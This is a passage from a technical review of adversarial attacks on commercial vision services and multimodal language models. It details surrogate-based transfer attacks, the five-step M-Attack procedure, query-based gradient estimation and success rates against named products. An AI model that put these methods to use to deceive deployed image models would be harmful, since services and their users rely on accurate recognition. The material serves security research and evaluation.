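Baidu looks the most vulnerable by plain error rate, with Alibaba third, but Alibaba ranks first when vulnerability is measured by the correct answers that the attack turned into errors. The attack was powerful on all four services, but more than half of the plain error rate on Tencent and Baidu existed before the attack. A general service is unlikely to be that bad at recognising ordinary objects, so much of the initial error probably comes from matching its labels to ImageNet's, which distinguish between dozens of dog breeds.

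In the study by Mao and colleagues, the error rate on unaltered pictures is harder to determine. Three of their nine attacks search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and such small changes rarely transfer to another model. The regression still predicts that Google misclassified about 18% of those pictures and Baidu about 14%, against about 2% for Amazon and 1% for Alibaba. If the changes had no effect, ordinary errors would account for most of Google's and Baidu's average error rates, and the typical attack would have added only about five percentage points. But the researchers report that the four services were about equally accurate on unaltered pictures. If so, Google and Baidu must have been sensitive even to very small changes.

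The same doubt affects one of the researchers' recommendations. They found that attacks worked better on images that the surrogate misclassified before any alteration, and they advise attackers to start from those. But such images may be hard for every model. A service that already misclassified the unaltered images would produce the same result, and the researchers did not subtract those errors.

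### Laboratory findings that held and failed

Mao and colleagues compared their results with six findings from experiments in which researchers controlled the target.

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Partly held: matches were rare, but clearly above zero |
| One-step attacks transfer better than many-step ones, and both better than attacks that seek the smallest change | Held |
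| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Failed: the best depth was in the middle or made no difference |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | Failed: no architecture was best throughout |
| A larger limit per pixel raises success | Partly held: the total amount of change mattered more |
| A larger lead for the wrong category on the surrogate raises success | Failed for raw scores, held for probabilities |

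The one-step fast gradient sign method misled the services about seven percentage points more often than PGD, its many-step version. Mao and colleagues suggest that an attack that uses too much information about the surrogate becomes specific to it, which fits the ResNet-50 and VGG-16 results in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The advice from Mao's group to start with the one-step method is now dated, and they did not test attacks designed to keep many small steps from overfitting. In the test by Niu and colleagues, a momentum attack from 2018 reduced Alibaba's accuracy to 44.8%, and GGS reduced it to 15.7%.

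The finding about surrogate depth came mainly from VGG networks. VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 did equally well, and VGG-16 did about eight points better. Among the ResNets, depth made no difference for objects, but on faces the smallest did better than the largest. An attacker therefore can't pick the best surrogate by size and would have to try several.

The last finding in the table concerns attacks that continue after the surrogate has given the wrong answer, to make it more confident in that answer. Laboratory researchers measured this confidence by the gap between the two highest raw scores. But doubling all the raw scores doubles the gap without changing any answers. Mao and colleagues found that the gap predicted success much better after they converted the scores into probabilities.

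#### More training data for the surrogate

Pretraining made the largest difference to the surrogates' training data in the study. Surrogates without it were trained on only about 4,000 pictures in ten categories. Pretrained surrogates were first trained on all of ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, and were about five points more accurate.

Pretraining the surrogate lowered the average misclassification rate from about 15% to 13% and raised the matching rate from about 5.6% to 7.6%. On faces, it raised success in both directions by one or two points. Mao and colleagues think a better surrogate may more reliably identify the direction toward a wrong category, while its boundaries differ more from the service's. They did not test this explanation.

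An attacker who collects far more pictures may thus gain almost nothing in an untargeted attack on a service, even though shared images had a strong effect in the experiments by Richards and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because the extra pictures need not come from the service's training data. Nobody outside the companies knows whether ImageNet brought the surrogates any closer to that data. For the object task, the researchers also retrained only the last layer of the pretrained surrogates, so these differed from the other surrogates in training method as well as training data.

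Training the surrogate on adversarial examples gave little advantage here, although Awad and colleagues found such hardened surrogates more effective against ordinary models. The training raised misclassification by about one point for objects and lowered success on faces by about two. The researchers had trained these surrogates on small sets of pictures, apart from any pretraining, and used an early form of adversarial training. The result still gives reason to doubt that a hardened surrogate can make up for missing training data when attacking a real service.

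#### Random noise

The finding about the total amount of change raises a more basic problem. The limit per pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, ignores how many values change. The L2 norm takes all of them into account:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. Changing one of them by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 0.1, while changing all of them by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of about 89. The largest single change is the same in both cases. Across the attacks in the study, misclassification had a correlation above 0.8 with the L2 norm and at most 0.41 with the largest single change. This is another possible explanation for the success of the one-step method, which changes nearly every value by the maximum amount allowed.

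Mao and colleagues then tried an attack that uses no gradient. They randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 0.1 and repeated this up to 1,000 times, stopping once the surrogate misclassified the picture. Google misclassified 39.1% of the resulting pictures, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. All four rates are far above the averages for the nine attacks.

The researchers conclude that a larger L2 norm makes attacks transfer, but the services may simply make mistakes on visibly noisy pictures, however the noise was produced. Szegedy and colleagues had checked for this using noise not chosen by a model, and the services would need the same check. If most of the success at this budget comes from noise, the surrogate's training data can't matter much, because the attack hardly depends on what the surrogate has learned. The predicted rates for VGG-16 with the one-step method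 are only 5 to 13 points higher than those for noise, which is a rough estimate of the gradient's contribution.

### Architecture, compression and resizing

A transfer attack may do poorly on a commercial service for reasons other than unknown training data. The attacker also does not know the model's architecture, and the service may compress or resize a picture before passing it to the model. Laboratory tests can vary these obstacles one at a time.

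Attacks can succeed much less often when the target's architecture differs from that of the model used to compute them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, computed attacks on Inception-v3 and tried them on other public ImageNet classifiers. Their method succeeded on 95.2% of pictures against the closely related Inception-v4 and 89.9% against ResNet-50, but only 56.7% against ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes a picture as a series of patches. All the classifiers used the same categories, so a low success rate against a service that uses transformers would be weak evidence about its training data.

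Attackers can recover part of this loss by using many surrogates. In Yang and colleagues' method, the attacker draws four of 20 public models at random for each step, which takes no more computation per step than reusing the same four. With a standard momentum attack, average success on eight other models rose from 72.6% to 88.4%, and success on ViT-B rose from 54.7% to 77.3%.

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, warn about the route a picture takes through a service. They list several ways in which laboratory tests give the attacker an unfair advantage:

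- **Compression:** customers often send pictures as JPEG files, which discard fine detail and may discard part of the perturbation. Many tests feed the exact pixel values to the model.
- **Resizing:** a service shrinks a large photograph to the size its model expects. Many tests add the perturbation after that step, as if the attacker knew the size and could reach the model's input directly.
- **Invalid pixels:** some attacks produce values below 0 or above 255, which a local model accepts but no image file can hold.

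Wu and colleagues ran three query attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, once on local models and once through an interface that receives encoded pictures. Two of the attacks did much worse through the interface, and the third succeeded on only about 5% of pictures either way. The interface was apparently DeepAPI, a service they had built around well-known public networks. If so, the training data were no obstacle, and the preprocessing alone explains the difference. One of the two weakened attacks estimates gradients from small changes to the picture, and shrinking a picture can skip the changed pixels.

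Transfer attacks seem to be affected much less, because they do not require learning from the service's answers. Niu and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with attacks computed on ResNet-50. The table gives average success on nine models, including ResNet-50.

| Attack | No preprocessing | JPEG compression | Random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (2018) | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
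| ANDA (2024) | 64.7% | 57.9% | 66.0% |
| PGN (2023) | 76.5% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| GGS | 82.1% | 79.0% | 82.2% |

Compression lowered the success rates of these attacks by between half a point and seven points, but resizing did not lower them. The images were only 299 pixels wide, so a service that greatly shrinks large photographs could weaken the attacks more. Even so, the warning by Wu and colleagues applies mainly to attacks that rely on queries.

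The results of Niu and colleagues also give a rough measure of the combined effect of all the obstacles at a service, including the unknown training data, the unknown architecture and the preprocessing. GGS removed about 74% of the correct answers on the four tagging services. In the laboratory, it succeeded on about 80% of pictures against unfamiliar models with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and on about 94% with three surrogates. The loss at the services was therefore between about 6 and 20 points, depending on which surrogates the researchers used there. Some of the effects may have offset each other, since an untargeted attack has many more possible wrong answers at a service with thousands of labels.

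All these surrogates were trained on ImageNet, and the test images came from it too. The services may also have been trained on ImageNet, so these results may not apply when the surrogate and the service share no training data.

### Small tests on services in 2025

The success rates from 2025 are several times higher than the averages in Mao and colleagues' study, even though the newer tests used a smaller perturbation budget, usually 16/255. Better attacks explain part of the increase. The newer tests also report results for selected strong attacks, while the older averages include every weak combination. Differences in scoring may explain much of the rest.

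Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, used only pictures that the service had classified correctly, which avoided the problem of initial errors. They computed the attacks on a transformer and randomly varied its internal calculations so that the perturbation would not fit that one model too closely. The method succeeded on 86% of 50 pictures on Baidu's service and 80% on Alibaba's, while two older methods reached between 74% and 78%. With so small a sample, the lead over the older methods amounts to only a few pictures. The high rates for all three methods are more informative, because even the weakest misled the services on about three-quarters of the pictures they had classified correctly.

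In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested Baidu's service, which they say recognises more than 100,000 categories. They chose 60 pictures at random from a standard set of 1,000 and used Inception-v3 as the only surrogate. An attack succeeded under "Not Max" if the highest-scoring label was wrong. It succeeded under the stricter "Not Top5" only if all five of the highest-scoring labels were wrong, so moving a correct label lower within the top five did not count.

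Zhang and colleagues show the success rates only in a bar chart, but they report that their method was at least 5% ahead of the other methods under both criteria. If that means percentage points, the lead could be as small as three pictures out of 60, which is too few to rank the methods because chance could easily produce it. A sample of this size can show that an attack often works on the service, but not how success varies across 100,000 categories, most of which do not appear in the sample.

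Zhang and colleagues chose their 60 pictures at random and do not mention removing those that Baidu misread before any attack. In the test by Niu and colleagues, Baidu was right about only 48.5% of unaltered pictures. At that rate, about 31 of the 60 pictures would have counted as successes without any attack. The stricter criterion should reduce this number. Testing Baidu on the 60 unaltered pictures would show the actual number and take only 60 more requests.

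Other recent figures are not comparable because they measure something different. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports 92% success on 50 pictures on Baidu's service, but its attack also uses the service's answers. Xu and colleagues attacked image search, where the service looks for similar pictures instead of naming an object. Their success ranged from 53% on Google to 84% on Baidu.

There is even less evidence on targeted attacks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) presents examples in which Google Cloud Vision gave altered pictures the attacker's chosen label, including one labeled "American lobster" with a score of 0.89. The older attack used for comparison succeeded in only one of the examples. Because the examples were selected, they show that a targeted transfer attack on Google's service is possible, but not how often such attacks fail.

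## Public models trained on web images and the likelihood of hidden overlap

Most tests on commercial services use surrogates trained on ImageNet, a collection that an attacker can inspect. Many models that people download today were instead trained on billions of web images. If a company also trained its service on web images, the two models may have many training images in common, and the attacker benefits from this overlap without holding any of those images. For this reason, Suya and colleagues treat pretrained models in their survey as a separate resource from the attacker's own data.

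A simple calculation gives a sense of how large such an overlap could be. Suppose both developers pick images at random from the same pool of $N$ web images. They would then have about $|D_S||D_V|/N$ images in common, so the expected image overlap, by the definition that Richards and colleagues use, is

$$\frac{\min(|D_S|, |D_V|)}{N}$$

If the surrogate's 2.3 billion training images and the service's 2 billion were drawn at random from the same pool of 10 billion, about 460 million images would appear in both sets, or 20% of the surrogate's images. The pool size is invented, and real developers do not pick images at random. The overlap would be larger if both developers kept only clear pictures with good captions, and smaller if the company behind the service added licensed or private pictures.

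### CLIP and the collections behind it

The most widely used public models of this kind are versions of CLIP, the image-text model that Xu and colleagues used as a surrogate. *X-Transfer Attacks* sets out how CLIP learns. The developer takes a batch of $b$ pictures, each with a text that describes it. With $u_j$ for the numbers that CLIP's image encoder gives picture $j$, and $w_j$ for those that its text encoder gives the text, training lowers the loss

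$$-\frac{1}{2b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_j,w_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_j,w_k)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_j,w_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_k,w_j)/\tau}}\right]$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss falls when each picture is closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and each text is closer to its own picture. Nobody has to label anything, so a developer can use as many captioned pictures as the web offers.

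OpenAI has not disclosed the training data for its original CLIP model (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *OpenLVLM-MIA*). Other developers have trained public versions, called OpenCLIP, on open collections such as LAION-2B-en, which has about 2.3 billion pairs of images and English texts. An attacker who uses an OpenCLIP model as a surrogate can look up its training data. With OpenAI's version, the attacker knows neither the surrogate's training images nor the service's.

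For commercial models, outsiders can only say how likely overlap is. Microsoft says it trained Florence on billions of text-image pairs, which suggests web data but doesn't confirm it. Most of the summaries developers have published under EU law mention Common Crawl, the web archive LAION took its links from, but a developer could have used the archive only for text.

There is better evidence that separately gathered web collections have similar distributions. Miyamoto and colleagues took 1,000 images from LAION-2B-en and 1,000 from COYO-700M, another web collection from about the same time, and excluded exact copies of training images. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random image from one group a higher score than a random image from the other, was only 0.554. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would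 give 1.

A company that collected pictures from the web might therefore have nearly the same distribution as LAION, even if the two shared few files. But a test on 2,000 images can miss small differences. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that large web collections differ, often in ways that people can't see.

### Altered pictures on commercial multimodal models

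Companies now also sell image recognition as part of multimodal language models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. These models have no fixed list of labels, so an attacker can instead try to make the model describe an altered picture as if it were a different one, called the goal picture here.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, did this with an attack called M-Attack:

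1. Choose a picture to alter and a goal picture, for example one of a child eating cake.
2. Crop a random part of each, usually at least half of the picture, and enlarge it to full size.
3. Run both crops through three CLIP image encoders.
4. Change the first picture's pixels slightly so that the encoders give the two crops more similar lists of numbers.
5. Repeat 300 times with new crops, then send the altered picture to the commercial model and ask for a description.

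With $E_i$ for the $m$ encoders, $c$ and $c'$ for the random crops and $g$ for the goal picture, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\big(E_i(c(x+\delta)),\ E_i(c'(g))\big)$$

The attack used three encoders and a perturbation budget of 16/255. One encoder, ViT-g-14, was trained on LAION-2B. The other two, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, were apparently OpenAI's original models, so nobody outside OpenAI knows which images they were trained on.

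The researchers scored the attack by having the commercial model describe both the altered picture and the goal picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counted as a success. The main test used 100 pictures, and a larger one used 1,000.

| Model | 100 pictures, rating above 0.3 | 1,000 pictures, rating above 0.3 | 1,000 pictures, rating above 0.5 |
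|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 86.8% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 76.3% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | Not tested | Not tested |
| o1 | 94% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | Not tested | Not tested |

In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues reported results on newer models with an attack called O-Attack. They used the same three encoders, the same budget and 1,000 pictures, but required a rating above 0.5. O-Attack compares the pictures at several late layers of each encoder instead of only at the output, and also uses written descriptions of both pictures. At each step it randomly switches off parts of the encoders, and it favours changes on which the encoders agree. All of this is meant to stop the perturbation from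 fitting the surrogates too closely.

| Model | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 70.6% |

O-Attack worked less well with smaller changes. Its average success rate on the first six models in the table fell from 81.4% at a budget of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. The altered pictures also misled models that had to answer specific questions instead of giving a description. Average accuracy on a standard set of questions fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Letting a model reason for longer did not protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a lot of reasoning.

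*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) gives examples from the ordinary chat websites of even newer models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the models that misdescribed altered pictures, and in one example three models described a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples from an attack that also adapts to the models' responses, so they do not show how often a pure transfer attack would work.

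### How much shared data could explain

Shared web images may contribute to these success rates but can't fully explain them. M-Attack averaged 36.2% success on the ten commercial models and O-Attack averaged 77.1%, although both used the same three encoders and therefore the same training images. In the 2025 tests, an older attack called AttackVLM used only the LAION-trained encoder and succeeded on at most 2% of pictures. Any overlap between that encoder's training images and those of GPT-4o or Gemini was therefore of little use without a good attack. Overlap might still be necessary if the better attacks work by changing features that the encoder and the commercial model both learned from the same pictures.

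The scoring accounts for part of the highest success rates. On GPT-4o, raising the required rating from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered success from 86.8% to 61.4%, and requiring more than 0.9 lowered it to 5.6%. Li and colleagues also listed keywords for each goal picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the pictures, but matched every keyword for only 13%. The rating model was also instructed to give a high score when one description merely added information to the other, so a description that mentioned both the original object and the goal could count as a success. Still, the scoring did not let every attack pass, since AttackVLM hardly ever succeeded under the same rule.

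Similar encoders are another possible cause. Many public multimodal models contain a CLIP image encoder, so an attacker who downloads CLIP has something close to part of the target. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP encoders to mislead more than 20 models built on CLIP. LLaVA 1.6, a public model with a CLIP encoder, was the model that O-Attack misled most often, at 95.5%.

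*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, gives a rough idea of how much a different encoder protects the target. The attacks succeeded about 82% of the time against a CLIP encoder, 52% against EVA-CLIP, 45% against SigLIP and 39% against InternViT. The paper calls this a preliminary probe. The encoders differ in design, training method and data, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these. Companies rarely say which encoder their commercial models use, so it is as hard to check for a similar encoder as for shared training data.

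Using several surrogates helps. In the same study, success on GPT-4o was 13% with one surrogate and 16% with another, but 41% with both. Adding two more raised it only to 45%. O-Attack's average fell from 81.4% with three encoders to 60% with one. Each extra surrogate brings a different architecture and also its own training images, which may happen to be closer to the target's, so these results do not rule out shared data.

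#### Comparisons between surrogates

The training objective is hard to separate from the data. Hu and colleagues compared surrogates with the same architecture, one trained on LAION's images and texts and the other on ImageNet's categories. They attacked models that outline the objects in a picture and measured how well the outlines matched the correct ones. With a budget of 8/255, the LAION surrogate was much more effective:

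| Target | No attack | ImageNet surrogate | LAION surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Seg, ViT-B | 46.2 | 24.4 | 4.2 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-L | 50.4 | 36.9 | 22.4 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-B | 46.2 | 25.5 | 11.6 |
| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50 | 54.9 | 33.6 | 13.3 |

The LAION surrogate was trained on different images, but it was also trained to match images with text, as were the CLIP encoders inside the targets. Hu and colleagues name the web-scale data, the training objective and the details of training as possible causes, and their comparison changes all three at once.

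Li and colleagues removed one encoder at a time from M-Attack. Removing the LAION-trained encoder reduced success from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0, a larger drop than removing either of the others caused. This would be expected if those models had learned from images in LAION, but the encoder also uses the smallest patches, 14 pixels wide, and the researchers attribute its effect to the finer detail. On Claude 3.5, in contrast, removing ViT-B/32, which uses patches 32 pixels wide, reduced success from 26% to 3%, while removing the LAION-trained encoder reduced it to 17%.

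Nie and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of training data alone when they added a second ViT-B/32, this one trained on LAION, to their three encoders. Average success barely changed, rising from 81.4% to 82.2%. It rose by about five points on GPT-5.4 and fell by about three on Gemini 3.1. The extra model may have added little because one of the original three, ViT-g-14, was already trained on LAION.

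A better test would replace OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with the LAION version and keep everything else the same. Both are free to download, but none of these studies reports that comparison. A higher success rate would show that one collection produced a better surrogate, but not that the service had trained on that collection, since a larger or more varied collection could give an encoder more widely useful features.

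Surrogates trained on very large collections can also transfer badly. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that attacks computed on the image encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, two public multimodal models, transferred poorly to other models. Qwen-VL's encoder is a version of CLIP, but its features formed a separate cluster from those of LLaVA's CLIP encoder. *VEAttack* suggests that further training had made the features specific to each model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that encoders differ in which regions of the same picture they treat as important, so a perturbation concentrated on one encoder's regions may miss another's. Overlap from an early stage of training can therefore become much less useful to an attacker if a company continues to train the model on other data.

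### Testing whether an image was in the training set

Membership inference is a way to look for overlap directly. The tester asks whether a model learned from a particular image, called a member if it did and a non-member if it did not. On a multimodal model, most methods go through the same steps:

1. Send the image with an instruction such as a request for a description.
2. Record the text and, if the service provides them, the probabilities that the model gave to each word.
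3. Turn these into a score, for example the model's average confidence in its own words.
4. Compare the score with a threshold chosen on images whose membership is known.

Membership inference relies on the idea that a model may respond more confidently to a picture it has seen before. Miyamoto and colleagues report that one method reached an AUROC of 0.82 on VL-MIA, the first public benchmark for these models. But the members and non-members in that benchmark are different kinds of picture. In one half, members are Flickr photographs from before 2014 and non-members are Flickr photographs from after 2024. In the other half, members are LAION images and non-members are pictures that the image generator DALL-E made from the same captions.

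Zhu and colleagues trained a small classifier on 300 pictures from each half. It used only the pictures, with no output from the multimodal model, yet it beat most of the membership tests. The researchers then recombined the groups so that both contained only members or both contained only non-members. A valid membership test should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these pairs. The table gives the AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 for Max Rényi, a well-known method that measures how uncertain the model is about its next words.

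| Groups compared | Does membership differ? | Membership test | Pictures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new Flickr photographs | Yes | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| LAION images and DALL-E pictures | Yes | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Old Flickr photographs and LAION images | No, both members | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| New Flickr photographs and DALL-E pictures | No, both non-members | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The membership test separated the groups better when they did not differ in membership, so its results reflected the kind of picture. An attacker could make the same mistake with a commercial service by comparing its responses to LAION images and recent photographs. A clear difference might seem to prove that the service's model was trained on LAION, when the model had only responded differently to older pictures.

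Differences in age are the easiest to notice, but *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes two others. A tester who tries to repeat the original selection of images will usually do it slightly differently, and two groups that match on average may still differ in their unusual examples. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked several recent text and image benchmarks and found severe differences in most of them. One exception was LAION-MI, a benchmark of LAION images.

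#### Results with matched images

Miyamoto and colleagues built a fairer test by training their own version of LLaVA entirely on public data, with an image encoder trained on LAION-2B-en. They could therefore check whether each of 6,000 images was a member of the training data, and they chose non-members from similar sources. Ten membership tests scored between 0.41 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Even with access to the model's word probabilities, the best test identified only 7.8% of members when set to wrongly flag 5% of non-members.

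Suppose a tester tries that method on 1,000 web images, 100 of which are in a service's training set. It would flag about 8 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so only about 15% of the flagged images would be from the training set. An attacker could not use such a test to choose the public encoder that shares the most images with the service.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the methods did little better than chance when members and non-members came from the same distribution. One reason they give is that a model that sees each of a huge number of images only once has little chance to memorise any of them. Another is that a single image gives a very noisy signal, and a third is that developers often replace the original captions with new ones that a tester does not have. The methods worked better when a developer had trained a model several times on a small collection, when the tester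 had the exact training texts, or when the tester judged a whole set of images together.

Testing sets of images is the most relevant of these to hidden overlap, since an attacker would want to know whether a service had used a collection rather than one particular picture. Averaging over many images makes a weak signal easier to detect, but it also makes any difference between the sets easier to detect. In Miyamoto and colleagues' benchmark for the LAION-trained encoder, the pictures alone gave an AUROC of 0.554, higher than the 0.526 reached by the best membership test. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes tests for sets and states that they rely on the reference images having the same distribution as the images under test.

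#### Commercial models

A commercial service usually gives the tester less information than these experiments assume. *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models* (2023) studied CLIP itself and counted access to its embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces for images and texts, as black-box access. A service that returns only a description does not provide these embeddings.

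*Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) presents an attack that needs only one description of a picture. The attack uses a separate public encoder to measure how well the description fits the picture, and treats a close fit as a sign that the picture was in the training data. The researchers report that this works on GPT-4 and Claude-3 as well as on public models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not published lists of their training images, so outsiders can't confirm which test images were in them. A close fit may also mean only that the picture was easy to describe.

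*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) objects more generally that a tester cannot know how often a test raises false alarms without non-members that are otherwise just like the suspected members. Nobody outside the company can be sure that an old web image is a non-member. Photographs taken after the model's release certainly are, but they are newer than everything the model learned from, which reintroduces the age difference that made the early results misleading.

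## Queries, synthetic images and small samples in place of the missing data

An attacker who can't find out which pictures a company used for training can still send pictures to its model. Each answer reveals a little about the boundaries between the model's categories, which is what the attacker wanted to learn from the training data. An attacker who can get thousands of answers about one picture doesn't need a surrogate model, and one who gets fewer can use them to choose among public surrogates or train a new one on pictures the service has labelled. Some models accept no queries from outsiders, so the attacker has to work with a few pictures of the right kind.

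### From uploaded digits to Google's own model

The earliest attacks on commercial platforms avoided the problem of unknown data because Papernot and colleagues uploaded the handwritten digits on which Amazon and Google trained the models. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues point out that the experiment used Google's Prediction API, not Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on its own pictures.

"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" (2018) describes what it calls the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. Each pixel value in a photograph of two skiers was changed by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The service's top label for the altered photograph was "Dog", with a score of 91%, though it also returned "Snow" and "Winter". It had not returned "Dog" for the original. The attack succeeded without Google's training data, but a success rate can't be estimated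 from a single picture.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

The attack on the skiers needed no surrogate because it estimated the gradient from Google's own scores. The simplest way to do this is to test one pixel value at a time. Let $P(t \mid x)$ be the score that the target gives the chosen label $t$ for picture $x$, and let $e_i$ be a picture that is zero everywhere except at pixel value $i$. The attacker raises that value by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two scores:

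$$\frac{\partial P(t \mid x)}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{P(t \mid x + h e_i) - P(t \mid x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. Ilyas and colleagues instead change all the values at once with patterns of random noise $u_j$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[P(t \mid x + \sigma u_j) - P(t \mid x - \sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j$$

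Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The estimate moves the picture towards patterns that raise the score and away from those that lower it. With 50 patterns, an estimate takes 100 queries. It is much rougher than the full gradient, but the attacker only needs a direction that tends to raise the score.

A commercial service complicates this because it returns scores for only a few labels. If "dog" is not among the labels for the skiers, the attacker has no score to follow. The researchers therefore worked backwards:

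1. Start with a picture of a dog, which the service labels correctly.
2. Move it slightly closer to the photograph of the skiers, as long as "dog" stays in the answer.
3. Estimate the gradient of the score for "dog" and use it to raise that score.
4. Repeat until the picture differs from the skiers by no more than the perturbation budget.

If the service returns labels without scores, the attacker can send many noisy copies of the picture and count how often the chosen label survives. That share then takes the place of the score. The researchers measured what each restriction costs by attacking Inception-v3, a public ImageNet model, with randomly chosen wrong labels and a budget of 0.05:

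| What the model returns | Targeted success | Median queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all categories | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The attack took about four times as many queries when the model returned only the top score, and more than 200 times as many when it returned no scores.

### Letting surrogates suggest the changes

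Later attacks saved queries by computing the changes on surrogates and using the service mainly to check them. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, repeated the attack on the skiers in this way. They too began with a picture that already had the chosen label and gradually altered it to look like the photo of the skiers, but they computed the gradient on a set of public ImageNet models. They needed about 500 queries on average, and estimate that the original attack took about 20,000, based on its roughly 170 gradient steps.

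The same method needed a median of 8 to 11 queries against four public ImageNet models and succeeded on 69% to 95% of pictures. Those targets shared their training data and categories with the surrogates, whereas Google used non-public data and different labels. Part of the increase from about 10 queries to 500 is therefore probably due to the missing data. The rest could come from Google's architecture or from the procedure, which took at least 40 queries on Cloud Vision because it shrank the difference between the pictures in small steps.

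Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, used the answers for a different purpose, to find out which surrogates resemble the target. They gave each of $N$ surrogates $S_i$ a weight $w_i$ and computed the altered picture from the weighted sum of their losses:

$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell(S_i(x'),\, t)$$

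The first query weights all the surrogates equally. If it fails, the attacker makes two versions of the picture, one with a single surrogate's weight raised and one with it lowered, sends both, and keeps the weights that worked better. With 20 surrogates, the attacker searches over 20 numbers instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values. In a laboratory test against VGG-19, the first query produced the chosen label for 54% of pictures, and allowing up to 50 queries raised that to 96%.

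The quality of the surrogates limits the search. Cai and colleagues saved a sequence of altered pictures from an attack on VGG-19 and sent them to other models that returned only labels. The pictures misled most of those models almost every time, but the success rate was only 63% on a large vision transformer, whose design differs from nearly all of the surrogates.

The researchers tested the attack on Cloud Vision with 100 ImageNet pictures that the service had labelled correctly, and counted any wrong answer as a success. They succeeded on 91% of the pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture.

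### Why 20,000, 500 and 2.9 are not steps on one scale

The reported cost of attacking Google fell by a factor of thousands in about four years, but the attackers had different goals, so the costs aren't directly comparable.

| Attack | Service | Pictures | Goal | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues (2018) | Google | 1 | "Dog" for a photograph of skiers | About 20,000, as estimated by Juuti and colleagues |
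| Juuti and colleagues (2019) | Google | 1 | "Canidae" (dog-like mammals) for the same photograph | About 500 |
| Cai and colleagues (2022) | Google | 100 | Any change of the top label | 2.9 on average |
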